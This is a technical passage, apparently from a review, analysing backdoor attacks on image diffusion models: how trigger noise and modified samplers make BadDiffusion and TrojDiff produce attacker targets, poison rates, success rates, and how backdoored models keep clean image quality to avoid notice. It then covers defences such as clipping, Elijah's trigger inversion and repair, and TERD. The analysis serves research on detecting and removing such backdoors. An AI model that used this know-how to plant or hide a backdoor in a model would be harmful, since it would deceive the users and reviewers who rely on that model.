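- **A class the model already knows** (In-D2D in the paper). For CIFAR-10 this was horses. For CelebA, here at 64×64 pixels, it was smiling faces with heavy makeup and a slightly open mouth.
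- **A class from outside the training data** (Out-D2D). Models of photographs and faces had to produce handwritten eights from MNIST.
- **A single image** (D2I), a picture of Mickey Mouse. This is the same kind of target as BadDiffusion's.

When the target class is already in the training set, the attack needs no outside data. Each horse image in a training batch is used twice, once with ordinary noise and once with triggered noise. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is horses, so about 9% of the training examples carry the trigger.

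For the other two targets, the attacker adds a separate batch of target images at each training step. Chen and colleagues describe these batches as "50% and 10% smaller" than the clean ones for the outside class and the single image respectively. They explain the difference by saying a whole class is harder to learn, which makes sense only if they mean 50% and 10% of the clean batch's size. If so, about a third of the examples carry the trigger when the target is the outside class, and about 9% when it is the single image. The paper gives no poison rate, so any comparison with BadDiffusion's 5% or 10% depends on this reading.

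### Subtracting the trigger in the sampler

BadDiffusion adds its correction term to the target the network is trained to predict. TrojDiff leaves the trigger out of the target, so its loss on a poisoned example is ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

The loss looks ordinary, but the network still has to learn to recognise the trigger, subtract its contribution and rescale what remains, so the backdoor is in the weights. Suppose a pixel has δ = 1 and ε = 0.5. At γ = 0.6, the blended noise there is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7. For noise of 0.7, the network should predict 0.7 on a clean example but 0.5 on this one.

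Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, offer a general account of how this is possible. They trained diffusion models with pseudorandom noise that contained hidden regularities. When random values replaced the images, the networks predicted this noise better than is possible with truly independent noise, and they did worse than normal when independent noise was restored. Shuffling the same values removed most of the advantage, so the networks had learned the order of the values and not just their distribution. Deng and colleagues interpret TrojDiff's trigger as another such regularity, which training repeatedly pairs with the target, though their own experiments used number streams rather than triggers.

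An ordinary sampler can't make correct use of a TrojDiff network's answer. Take ᾱ_t = 0.36, so that √ᾱ_t = 0.6 and √(1−ᾱ_t) = 0.8, and keep δ = 1 and γ = 0.6. The noisy pixel is

x_t = 0.6·x_0 + 0.8 × (0.6ε + 0.4) = 0.6·x_0 + 0.48ε + 0.32

If the network predicts ε perfectly, the standard formula removes 0.8ε and divides by 0.6:

x̂_0 = x_0 + (0.32 − 0.32ε)/0.6 ≈ x_0 + 0.53·(1−ε)

The standard sampler overestimates the pixel by 0.53 on average, about a quarter of the range from black to white. With x_0 = 0.6 and ε = 0.5 it returns 0.87, and with ε = −1 it returns 1.67, which is brighter than white. The error is larger near the start of generation, where √ᾱ_t is smaller. At step 500 of the standard schedule, it averages 1.37.

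TrojDiff's sampler knows μ and γ and uses them to estimate the image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·γ·ε_θ − √(1−ᾱ_t)·μ) / √ᾱ_t

For the same pixel with ε = 0.5, this gives (0.92 − 0.24 − 0.32)/0.6 = 0.6, the correct value.

The rest of the step needs a matching change. For DDPM, Chen and colleagues write out a long expression that involves k_t. With the solution for k_t above, it reduces to

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·μ − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·γ·ε_θ) + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})·μ + γ·σ_t·z

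The sampler takes the trigger out of the array, makes an ordinary DDPM step with all the noise scaled by γ, and puts the trigger back at the weight it should have one step earlier. The DDIM version does the same around a DDIM step:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1}·x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})·μ + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}−σ_t²)·γ·ε_θ + γ·σ_t·z

TrojDiff's loss contains no term from either sampler, so one set of weights works with both. BadDiffusion's correction has the DDPM step rule built in, which ties its models to one kind of sampler.

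| | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Network's goal on a poisoned example | Noise plus a multiple of the stamped photograph | Noise only |
| Sampler for triggered noise | The ordinary DDPM sampler | A special version of DDPM or DDIM |
| Effect of moving from DDPM to DDIM | The attack mostly fails | The attack works, with the DDIM version of the special sampler |
| What the attacker supplies at generation | Triggered noise | Triggered noise and sampling code |

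### What control of the sampler means for the attack

Chen and colleagues assume the attacker returns only the trained weights to the user, who then generates images with an ordinary sampler. That sampler would neither draw triggered noise nor subtract the trigger, so the target would appear only when the attacker, or someone running the attacker's code, used the model.

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), a paper on defences, points out that the attacker has to switch manually to a separate reverse process to activate the backdoor. The sampler has to match the kind of noise it receives, so leaving the special sampler on all the time would not work. On ordinary noise it subtracts a trigger that isn't there, and in the example above it misjudges the pixel by 0.53·(ε−1), the same error with the opposite sign.

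The attack therefore fits an attacker who runs the model as an online service or distributes it with custom generation software. That attacker could also ignore the model and return a stored picture of Mickey Mouse, so for a single-image target the backdoor's only advantage seems to be that the picture doesn't have to be in the code. The backdoor adds more for a class target, because the network can make new examples on demand. But unlike BadDiffusion, the attack requires the sampling code to contain the trigger and the blending weights, which a reviewer could find there.

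*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) argues more broadly that all attacks with triggers in the initial noise have little practical value, because attackers cannot access the noise that a model draws on a victim's machine. This objection applies more strongly to TrojDiff than to BadDiffusion, since TrojDiff's attacker must also have access to the sampler.

Later attacks mostly kept the correction in the training objective. *VillanDiffusion* lists the need to modify samplers as a limitation of TrojDiff and avoids it by adapting the correction term in the training loss to the chosen sampler. *TooBad* writes the poisoned forward process as a weighted sum of target, noise and trigger, a form that covers both early attacks.

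### How often the attack succeeds

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned existing models for 100,000 steps and generated 10,000 triggered images to score each attack. They used the special DDPM and DDIM samplers, running DDIM with 100 steps and no fresh noise. The table shows results averaged over the blended and patch triggers.

| Dataset and sampler | Known class, success | Outside class, success | Single image, MSE |
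|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 84.70% | 99.55% | 0.0000125 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 84.40% | 98.15% | 0.0000400 |
| CelebA, DDPM | 94.65% | 99.45% | 0.000138 |
| CelebA, DDIM | 93.20% | 98.85% | 0.000351 |

The 84.7% for horses is better than it looks, because the classifier that scored the images recognises only 90.0% of real horses from the CIFAR-10 test set. The DDPM model matched that rate with the blended trigger, at 90.1%, but fell below it with the patch, at 79.3%. Truong and colleagues credit TrojDiff with more than 99% success on both datasets, but this is true only for the outside class with the DDPM sampler.

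On CelebA, with the blended trigger and DDPM, the classifier accepted 96.9% of the generated faces, compared with 89.6% of real test faces with the same attributes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the generated faces are closer to the training data than the test images are. The model may also be producing the most typical faces and leaving out the unusual ones that confuse the classifier. The scores can't show whether this is happening, because Chen and colleagues report recall, which measures variety, for clean images but not for triggered ones. A model that generated nearly the same convincing image every time could still score well.

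For the outside class, success rates do not reflect a loss of image quality. Chen and colleagues also measured attack precision, the share of triggered images that fall within the range of real examples of the class. Real eights score 77.0%. On CIFAR-10, the generated eights scored 75.4% with DDPM and 65.0% with DDIM, although the classifier still labeled over 98% of the DDIM images as eights.

The single-image errors on CIFAR-10 are about as small as BadDiffusion's at a 20% poison rate. On CelebA, the average combines very different errors for the two triggers. With DDPM, the MSE was 0.00001 for the blended trigger and 0.00027 for the patch.

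Changing the DDIM settings made little difference. In tests with horses and the blended trigger, Chen and colleagues varied η from 0 to 1 and the number of steps from 10 to 1000, and the success rate stayed between 85.4% and 89.5%. The formulas predict this stability because the special sampler recalculates its correction for whatever settings it runs with.

### What makes the attack fail

The model takes time to learn the backdoor, and the effect appears suddenly. In a test that used horses as the target class, the blended trigger and DDIM sampling, the attack's success rate was 0% after 20,000 training steps and 85.9% after 50,000. It levelled off at around 100,000 steps.

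A rate of exactly 0% is odd, because a model that ignored the trigger and generated ordinary CIFAR-10 images would produce a horse about one time in ten. The half-trained model must have been generating something else, probably in part because of the special sampler. A network that hasn't yet learned the trigger predicts it as part of the noise, and the sampler then subtracts it again.

Learning a class may also take more examples than learning one picture. If Chen and colleagues kept DDPM's usual batch of 128 images, the network had trained on about 256,000 triggered horse images by step 20,000. BadDiffusion was becoming dependable after about the same number of triggered examples.

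The amount of noise in the blend matters less. The attack's success rate was highest at γ = 0.6. At γ = 0.9, where the picture has a weight of only 0.1, the rate fell to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM, and some outputs belonged to the wrong class. At γ = 0.3, traces of the trigger remained in the generated images.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures at 0.9 to overlap between triggered and ordinary noise, but overlap alone can't explain them. The lower noise level by itself makes a typical triggered starting array on CIFAR-10 about e^32 times more likely under triggered noise than under ordinary noise. As with BadDiffusion at low poison rates, the limit must come from what a real network learns.

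A patch trigger needs some randomness inside the patch. When Chen and colleagues set γ to 0 there, making the patch perfectly white, a grey square appeared in the corner of the outputs. Attack precision changed by less than five points when the targets were horses or faces, but it fell from 75.3% to 40.1% for handwritten eights on CIFAR-10 with DDPM. When the target was a single image, the MSE rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024.

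A direct reason for this is that the sampler's formula multiplies the network's estimate by γ, so at γ = 0 the network has no influence on the pixels inside the patch. Their values depend only on the starting array and come out at almost exactly 0, which is mid-grey on a scale from −1 to 1. TrojDiff gives the less direct explanation that the model cannot turn fixed pixels into diverse outputs, but the square also spoiled the single-image target, which needs no diversity.

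The measured errors fit this explanation closely. If the patch is a tenth of the image's width and the target is pure black or white in that corner, a grey square alone would produce an MSE of 0.0022 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. On CelebA, Chen and colleagues measured 0.00223 with DDPM and 0.00226 with DDIM.

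## What a backdoor costs in clean image quality

Users judge a downloaded model by the images it makes from ordinary noise, so an attacker needs to keep those images good. In the first published results, the backdoored models all had better (lower) FIDs than the original. Chou and colleagues started from a public CIFAR-10 model with an FID of 14.83. After they implanted BadDiffusion at a 10% poison rate, the models for their ten trigger-target pairs scored between 7.42 and 10.98. With TrojDiff, Chen and colleagues got worse scores than the original. They started from a different public model with an FID of 3.18, and their backdoored versions scored between 4.59 and 4.81.

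Both attacks add a backdoor by fine-tuning a trained model, which changes FID even when the data contain no trigger. Fine-tuning tends to improve a weak starting model and damage a very good one. To isolate the backdoor's effect on FID, researchers need a control model that starts from the same weights and trains for the same length of time on only clean data.

### Why the first backdoored models looked better than the original

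A score of 14.83 is poor, since Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for a CIFAR-10 model of the same design. Part of the difference comes from the measurement, because FID is higher on average for smaller samples, and Chou and colleagues generated 10,000 images per model whereas Chen and colleagues used 50,000. But the same measurement later gave 7.42, so the downloaded weights also had room to improve.

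One possible reason is weight averaging. Developers of diffusion models usually keep a running average of the weights during training, because the averaged weights produce better images than the latest ones. The face model that Chou and colleagues downloaded has "ema", the usual abbreviation for such an average, in its name, but the CIFAR-10 model doesn't. If the CIFAR-10 model's weights are unaveraged, a little more training could easily improve its score.

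FID scores during fine-tuning support the view that training produced the gain. The table shows the models with a grey box trigger and a hat target.

| Poison rate | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 40 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.85 | 14.94 | 12.27 | 10.99 | 8.65 |
| 20% | 18.10 | 16.11 | 15.09 | 11.95 | 9.14 |
| 50% | 18.93 | 21.74 | 15.45 | 13.43 | 10.82 |

After 10 epochs, all three models scored worse than the original 14.83, and they improved on it only later. At every checkpoint, the models with more poison scored worse. If the backdoor itself improved the images, those models would have scored better.

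Chou and colleagues trained a clean control, but its result makes no sense as printed. A note under their full results gives an FID of "about 28.59" after 50 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 and says this "is better than the pre-trained clean models". Lower FID is better, and 28.59 is almost twice the pre-trained model's 14.83. The result is also hard to reconcile with the models at 5% poison, which trained for the same 50 epochs on data that were 95% clean and scored between 8.09 and 9.92. The missing 5% of clean examples can't plausibly account for a difference of about 20 points.

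The most likely explanation is a typing error. A score of 8.59 would be better than 14.83 and would fit the rest of the note, which describes the backdoored models as "competitive" with the clean control. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the conclusion changes. At 10% poison, the Stop Sign models would be about one point better than the control, and the Grey Box models would range from slightly better to 2.4 points worse.

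The models at 5% poison can roughly substitute for the control, since they had the same amount of training and their backdoors barely worked. Raising the poison rate from 5% to 20% made the attack reliable. With the Grey Box trigger, it also raised FID by 2.2 to 2.9 points for the three simplest targets (the box itself, the shifted box and the corner pattern) and by 0.4 for the hat, but did not raise it for the shoe. With the Stop Sign trigger, FID fell slightly for all five targets. On this estimate, a working backdoor raises FID by zero to three points, depending on the trigger and target.

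The same doubt applies to the face models. On CelebA-HQ, FID improved from 8.43 to between 7.25 and 7.51 at poison rates of 20% to 50%, but again there was no clean model trained for the same 100 epochs to compare against.

### TrojDiff's fairer baseline

Chen and colleagues compared their TrojDiff models with a control, a clean copy of each starting model fine-tuned at the same learning rate. On CIFAR-10 with the DDPM sampler, clean fine-tuning alone raised FID from 3.18 to 4.60. The worst average among the backdoored models was 4.80, which is 51% worse than the downloaded model but only 4% worse than the control.

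They also traced the rise in FID to the public training code. A model they trained from random weights with the same code settled at an FID of 5.23, so the code couldn't reproduce the quality of the model they had downloaded. Over 800,000 steps of further training, the downloaded model's FID drifted up toward that level, and the FID of a copy with a backdoor stayed close to it throughout.

The table gives averages over the blended and patch triggers. Precision reflects how plausible the images are, and recall how varied.

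| Model | DDPM: FID | Precision | Recall | DDIM: FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean fine-tuning | 4.60 | 81.3% | 61.4% | 4.25 | 81.1% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, known class | 4.72 | 81.9% | 59.9% | 4.37 | 82.2% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-10, outside class | 4.80 | 81.1% | 60.2% | 4.82 | 81.6% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, single image | 4.61 | 81.7% | 61.2% | 4.39 | 81.1% | 60.9% |
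| CelebA, clean fine-tuning | 5.88 | 81.8% | 52.2% | 6.29 | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CelebA, known class | 5.65 | 82.4% | 52.4% | 6.08 | 81.6% | 50.6% |
| CelebA, outside class | 5.55 | 82.6% | 51.8% | 6.28 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| CelebA, single image | 5.80 | 82.0% | 51.8% | 6.40 | 82.3% | 50.6% |

The backdoored models show no consistent loss in clean image quality. The largest average increase in FID is 0.57, for the handwritten-eights backdoor on CIFAR-10 with DDIM. On CelebA, most of the backdoored models score slightly better than the control. Recall falls by 1.5 points in the worst case and rises in others, so the backdoored models don't appear to lose variety.

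Differences this small may be due to chance. When Chou and colleagues trained what look like the same six BadDiffusion configurations in two separate experiments, the FID scores differed by 0.07 to 0.58. TrojDiff has only one clean control for each dataset and sampler, and doesn't measure how much that control would vary between training runs. The averages also hide large differences between triggers. For the known class on CelebA with DDIM, FID was 5.40 with the blended trigger and 6.75 with the patch.

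Chen and colleagues suggest that targeting a whole class reduces clean image quality more than targeting a single image because it uses more of the network's capacity. Only their CIFAR-10 averages with DDPM fit this. With DDIM, the known class and the single image have nearly the same FID (4.37 and 4.39), and on CelebA the single image has the highest FID of the three targets with either sampler.

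TrojDiff's advantage may come partly from how it builds its training batches. It adds triggered examples to a full batch of clean ones, so the network trains on as much clean data as it would without the attack. BadDiffusion instead turns clean examples into poisoned ones, so at a 90% poison rate only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images remain for ordinary training.

### When quality breaks down

BadDiffusion's clean images can become very bad, but only with some triggers. The table shows FID after 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

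| Trigger and target | 5% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Box to Corner | 9.92 | 12.86 | 20.10 | 28.52 | 55.42 |
| Grey Box to NoShift | 9.09 | 11.36 | 17.63 | 25.70 | 52.92 |
| Grey Box to Shift | 9.09 | 11.26 | 15.55 | 21.78 | 41.54 |
| Grey Box to Hat | 8.53 | 8.89 | 10.25 | 11.97 | 19.09 |
| Grey Box to Shoe | 8.22 | 8.13 | 8.42 | 9.01 | 12.25 |
| Stop Sign to NoShift | 8.09 | 7.97 | 7.68 | 7.38 | 7.22 |

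The other four Stop Sign pairs also stay below 8 at 90% poison. Those models had just as few clean examples as the Grey Box ones, so a shortage of clean data can't explain the collapse by itself.

The poisoned examples may make up for part of the shortage of clean examples. Each one mixes a photograph into the noisy array along with the target, and the network has to separate the photograph from the noise to give the right answer. It therefore continues to train on a version of its ordinary task even when the loss steers it toward the target.

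Chou and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. They suggest that a simple trigger makes training collapse more easily, and that colourful or complex targets protect against it. The results in the table are broadly consistent with this. With the grey box as the trigger, the plainest targets do the most damage and the shoe does the least. But a plain target is harmless when the trigger is a stop sign, so a simple target alone isn't enough to cause collapse.

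Calling this pattern overfitting doesn't explain how it arises. The network might lose some of its general ability to generate photographs, or it might respond to ordinary noise as if it contained the trigger and generate part of the target image. Either would raise FID. Looking at clean images from the 90% models would probably show which had happened, because a fault that adds 40 points to FID would be obvious.

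None of this hinders an attacker. BadDiffusion reliably produces its target image at poison rates of 10% to 20%, well before clean quality collapses. Even at 20%, the model with the worst trigger-target pair scores better on clean quality than the one the attacker downloaded, so a user who compared the two would see an improvement.

Training from scratch gave much worse scores. After 400 epochs, FID ran from 18.01 at 5% poison to 31.66 at 50%, compared with 8.53 to 20.10 for the same pairs after fine-tuning. Chou and colleagues say both kinds of training had converged, but 400 epochs at their batch size is about 156,000 steps, and the original DDPM recipe runs for 800,000. Without a clean model trained from scratch for the same time, the score of 18 can't be attributed to the backdoor. The rise from 18 to 32 as the poison rate grows is better evidence that the backdoor harms image quality,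 though it also reflects fewer clean examples.

### Other samplers and larger models

Changing the sampler hardly degrades BadDiffusion's clean images, although it mostly disables the attack. At a 10% poison rate, Chou and colleagues measured an FID of about 10.8 with DDIM and 9.3 with DPM-Solver, compared with 16.3 and 13.0 for the downloaded model. A user who switches to a faster sampler therefore gets good images and sees no sign that anything is wrong.

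*VillanDiffusion*, which extends the attack to these samplers, has similar CIFAR-10 results after 100 epochs of fine-tuning. At 10% poison with DPM-Solver, FID lies between 8.83 and 9.60 for the ten pairs, compared with 11.15 for the downloaded model. At 90% poison, the grey box trigger again gives worse images, with an FID of 30.87 for the NoShift target, compared with 12.08 for the stop sign trigger and hat target.

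*VillanDiffusion* lists the clean model's FID under the DDPM sampler as 11.16, 11.52, 11.56 or 14.83, depending on the trigger and target, even though a clean model has neither. With 11.16 as the baseline, BadDiffusion's apparent gain at 10% poison shrinks to between 0.2 and 3.7 points. The paper's results for six solver settings, including DPM-Solver, DEIS and UniPC, also agree to the last printed digit in nearly every CIFAR-10 entry. Different solvers would rarely match so exactly, so these rows probably come from one measurement.

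On high-resolution faces, the result reverses. *VillanDiffusion* describes its backdoored CelebA-HQ models as about 25% to 85% worse in FID than the clean one, but its full results span a wider range. With a glasses trigger, a cat target and 20% poison, FID rose by 15% with DDIM, by 31% with PNDM (another ODE sampler) and by 48% with most of the DPM-Solver group. In the worst case, a stop sign trigger with a hat target and the UniPC solver, FID tripled from 13.93 to 42.66, and the attack also failed.

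The paper suggests that longer training would lower these scores. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because these models had trained for 1,500 epochs, and BadDiffusion improved FID on the same dataset in 100 epochs. The later runs also used smaller batches (16 images instead of 64) and lower-precision arithmetic, either of which could reduce quality even without a backdoor. The missing control probably hid a small loss of quality in BadDiffusion's results, but here it may make the loss look too large.

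The measured loss in image quality can also depend on the sampler, even when the model's weights stay the same. *VillanDiffusion* includes an attack on a latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image. With a stop sign trigger, a hat target and a 70% poison rate, the backdoored model's FID was 4% worse than the clean model's under UniPC and 35% worse under DPM-Solver++, so an attacker who could choose which score to advertise would choose the UniPC one.

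Score-based models, which learn the score function directly, lost more image quality, and the backdoor worked less well. The clean model had an FID of about 10.87. To strengthen the backdoor, Chou and colleagues added examples that contained the trigger without a photograph behind it. With seven times as many of these as there were training images, FID rose to between 17.13 and 18.29, yet the average triggered output was still far from the target.

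FID scores from separate papers can't be used to rank the attacks, because the papers differ in starting weights, training time, sampler and sample size. TrojDiff's score of 4.8 isn't evidence that it preserves quality better than BadDiffusion, which scored 7.4. Ranking the attacks requires shared settings, which Lin and colleagues used in BackdoorDM.

### What FID can miss

Even with a perfect control, it would be hard to detect a backdoored model that occasionally produces the target image from ordinary noise. For the attacker, this could be worse than slightly blurry pictures, because a user who repeatedly sees the same unexpected image will become suspicious.

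FID is poor at detecting leaks of the target into clean outputs because it compares only the means and covariances of image features. Suppose a share p of the clean outputs are copies of the target, and the target lies a distance d from the average photograph in Inception's feature space. The copies move the mean by p·d, which adds only p²·d² to FID. They also add a variance of p(1−p)·d² in the direction of the target, but while p is small, this also raises FID by an amount roughly proportional to p².

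Suppose, for illustration, that d² is 200 and that real photographs have a variance of 1 in that direction.

| Share of clean images that are copies of the target | Copies among 10,000 images | Approximate increase in FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 13 |

Under these assumptions, a model could leak the target once in every 200 images and its FID would rise by less than 0.20, the gap between TrojDiff's worst DDPM average on CIFAR-10 and its control. Precision wouldn't reveal the leak either, because it would drop by at most half a point, and TrojDiff's precision scores already vary by more than that.

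Leaks are even harder to notice when the target is a class already in the training data. An extra horse looks like any other horse, and FID responds only weakly to a small change in the mix of classes. A classifier could measure whether horses still make up about a tenth of the clean images. Chen and colleagues trained such a classifier but report its results only for triggered noise.

One can test for leaks of a single-image target by generating images from ordinary noise and counting those whose MSE from the target is below a threshold. If none of 10,000 images fell below the threshold, the true leak rate would very probably be below 3 in 10,000. The papers on BadDiffusion and TrojDiff don't report this count. *VillanDiffusion* reports it for a related attack in which the trigger is a word or symbol added to a text prompt, but not for its noise triggers.

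In that experiment Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned pictures and left its text encoder, the part that turns a caption into numbers, unchanged. Some triggers barely altered the encoder's output, and with these the model produced the target almost as often without the trigger as with it. For one trigger on a small set of Pokémon captions, 24.4% of images from clean captions counted as the target, compared with 29.2% from triggered ones. The nonsense word "mignneko" changed the encoding more and gave both good clean images and a reliable backdoor.

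The text result doesn't carry over directly to noise. A frozen encoder can make two captions nearly identical before they reach the diffusion network, whereas a large patch in the initial noise stands out. The risk should be greatest with small patches, and BadDiffusion's trigger-size experiment is weak evidence for this. With the corner pattern as the target, FID rose each time the trigger shrank, from 8.90 with an 18×18 grey box to 10.36 with a 4×4 one, and from 7.63 to 10.39 with the stop sign. Leaks would raise FID, but so would a slight loss of quality in every image if the network had difficulty distinguishing clean noise from noise containing the trigger.

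## 2022 to 2025: finding the trigger and removing the backdoor

A backdoored model can pass every check a user runs on clean images, so a defender has to look for the trigger or change the sampler so that the trigger stops working. Chou and colleagues tried one defence of each kind in the BadDiffusion paper of December 2022. Within two years, other researchers could reconstruct a working trigger from the model's weights alone, and they found that an attacker could use the same method to make a better trigger.

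### Two early countermeasures

Adversarial neuron pruning comes from work on classifiers. Adding suitably chosen noise to a backdoored classifier's weights tends to make it assign every input to the attacker's class. Chou and colleagues looked for a similar effect in BadDiffusion models by perturbing the weights and measuring how close the outputs came to the target image.

The best runs came fairly close, with an MSE of 0.016 at a 5% poison rate and 0.013 at 50%, but the results were unstable. One model at 50% poison reached 0.013 in the third epoch and jumped to 0.106 in the fourth, which is the MSE between a blank image and the corner pattern. At 5% poison, doubling the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 made the error grow with every epoch. A real defender also couldn't tell when to stop, because calculating the MSE requires the target, which only the attacker knows.

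Chou and colleagues found the second countermeasure, clipping, by accident. Clipping forces every value of the image estimate x̂_0 into the valid pixel range from −1 to 1 at each step. For Grey Box to Hat at 20% poison, it raised the MSE from 0.000012 to 0.109, while FID rose only from 8.89 to 8.90.

Some triggered runs probably still produced the target image of the hat. For a clean model with clipping, the paper lists an MSE of 14.3, which is impossible on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and is presumably a misprint for 0.143. If runs that miss the target have an MSE of 0.143, an average of 0.109 means that about 24% of runs hit it. The same calculation with SSIM gives 26%. At a 70% poison rate, both measures give about a third.

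The paper suggests that clipping weakens the trigger and returns the sampler to its clean path, but leaves the mechanism to future work. The formulas for the attack support this suggestion. Putting BadDiffusion's training goal into the formula for the predicted image gives approximately

x̂_0 = y + [(1−√ᾱ_t)²/(2√ᾱ_t)]·r

At step 1000, the multiple of r is about 77, so at a pixel where r is 0.5, the sampler's estimate is close to 39, although the maximum allowed value is 1. The sampler gives the estimate very little weight this early, so the large value has only a small effect, but that effect keeps the trigger from fading as each step shrinks the array by about 1%. Clipping the estimate to 1 reduces the trigger to roughly 0.4 of its strength within 100 steps, while the attack needs it to stay at 0.98. Clipping hardly changes clean images, because estimates of ordinary pictures mostly stay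 within the allowed range.

In June 2023, the same three researchers retested clipping in *VillanDiffusion* with a wider set of samplers. Under ODE samplers, clipping damaged the clean images and usually left the backdoor working, so it was not a reliable general defence.

### Elijah recovers a trigger from one step

An and colleagues released Elijah in December 2023 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2024. It was the first system to both detect and remove backdoors in diffusion models. Elijah relies on trigger inversion, in which the defender treats the trigger as an array of unknown numbers and adjusts the numbers until the model reacts as a backdoored model would.

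Trigger inversion was already common for classifiers, where the defender searches for a small pattern that pushes images into one class and repeats the search for every class. A diffusion model has no classes to go through, and the defender doesn't know the target image. An and colleagues noticed that the attacks known at the time all shift the noisy arrays by some multiple of the trigger at every step, and that the network has to learn a matching shift to undo it.

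Checking this at every step would mean running the sampler again for each adjustment of the trigger. An and colleagues check only the first step of generation, where the defender knows exactly what a triggered input looks like: ordinary noise plus the trigger. Writing τ for the defender's guess, they minimise

L(τ) = ‖E[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λ·τ‖

The search starts from random values of τ. In each round, the defender adds τ to a batch of ordinary noise, passes the batch through the network once and averages the outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts τ to bring the average closer to λ·τ. An and colleagues repeat this 100 times for a DDPM and need no images.

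They set λ to 0.5 because it gave the best detection of the values they tried from 0 to 1. This value suits BadDiffusion, whose correction term at step 1000 is 0.503 times the trigger. If the trigger adds 0.5 to a pixel, an ideal clean network would output about 0.5 on average for that pixel, because its noise prediction at this step would include nearly the whole array. A BadDiffusion network would output about 0.25. The search therefore favours patterns that the network outputs at half strength.

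An all-zero trigger satisfies the formula in any model, clean or backdoored. This is a weakness because the result then depends on where the search starts and where it converges.

### How Elijah judges and repairs a model

The defender next generates 16 images from noise containing the recovered trigger and computes two scores. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images, which is close to zero if the model keeps producing the same target. Total variation measures how noisy each image is. A clean model tends to produce poor, noisy images from shifted noise because it never trained on such noise.

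To decide from the scores whether a model was backdoored, An and colleagues used either a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) or a simple threshold. They trained the forest on clean models and on models backdoored by attacks other than the one under test. They set the threshold using only clean models, so that it wrongly flagged 5% of them. They tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models.

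| Attack and model | Accuracy, random forest | Accuracy, uniformity threshold | Change in attack success after repair | Change in FID after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.0% | −100% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff with DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 100% | −100% | +4% |
| TrojDiff with DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 100% | −100% | +3% |
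| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | −96% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | −100% | −31% |
| VillanDiffusion, ODE samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | −100% | +17% |

Detection also worked for BadDiffusion at every poison rate from 5% to 90%, and for TrojDiff patches from 3×3 to 9×9 pixels. The 5% false-alarm rate would be a bigger problem on a site that hosts thousands of models. If one in 1,000 were backdoored, the detector would flag about 50 clean models for every backdoored one.

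For the repair, the defender keeps a frozen copy of the network, ε_f, and fine-tunes the original with three losses added together:

E‖ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + E‖ε_θ(ε, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + L_DDPM

The first loss teaches the network to treat triggered noise as the frozen copy treats ordinary noise. The second preserves its behaviour on ordinary noise, and the third is the usual training loss on clean images. The clean images can be 10% of the original training set or images generated by the backdoored model. The two sources worked about equally well in An and colleagues' tests, so a defender can repair a model without real data.

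Repairing the model without the third loss disabled the attacker's trigger after 20 updates, but running the inversion again found a different trigger that still produced the target. An and colleagues added the ordinary loss so that they could train for longer without ruining the clean images. The success rates in the table appear to come from the attacker's own trigger, so they don't show whether other triggers survive the full repair.

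Ordinary fine-tuning is not enough to remove the backdoor. When An and colleagues fine-tuned a BadDiffusion model on 10% of the clean data with the usual loss alone, the attack still succeeded almost every time. Their method, Elijah, reduced the success rate to zero within five epochs.

The Elijah paper also tested two attacks designed to defeat its own defence. One added Elijah's repair loss to the attacker's training objective. The other left the first step of generation clean and began the shift at the second. Neither attack implanted a working backdoor. Both kept an ordinary trigger and changed only the training, whereas the attacks that later got past Elijah optimised the trigger.

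### TERD cancels the unknown part

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, object to Elijah's fixed λ. They write every known attack in one form:

x_t = a·x_0 + b(t)·ε + c(t)·r

The defender can work out a and b from the ordinary forward process. The attacker chooses c(t), which rises from 0 at the target image to about 1 at the initial noise. On a poisoned example, the network's output differs from the true noise by a multiple d(t) of the trigger, and the defender doesn't know d(t) either.

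Elijah's value of 0.5 is right for BadDiffusion, because the formula for d(t) in Mo and colleagues' table approaches 0.5 for that attack. They nevertheless say that d(t) approaches 1 for BadDiffusion, and they describe Elijah's value as a compromise between that attack and TrojDiff. Their objection to 0.5 does hold for TrojDiff, where d(t) is 0.

TERD avoids having to know d(t). The defender adds the same candidate trigger to two different draws of noise, subtracts the true noise from each output and compares the remainders:

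L(r) = ‖[ε_θ(x_t(ε_1, r), t) − ε_1] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε_2, r), t) − ε_2]‖ − λ‖r‖

With a BadDiffusion trigger of 0.5 at some pixel and noise draws of 0.5 and −1, the network should return about 0.75 and −0.75. The remainder is 0.25 both times, so the difference is zero, and it would be zero for any other multiple of the trigger too. The last term of the loss rewards larger triggers and so keeps the search away from the all-zero solution. (Here λ is just a small weight, unrelated to Elijah's λ.)

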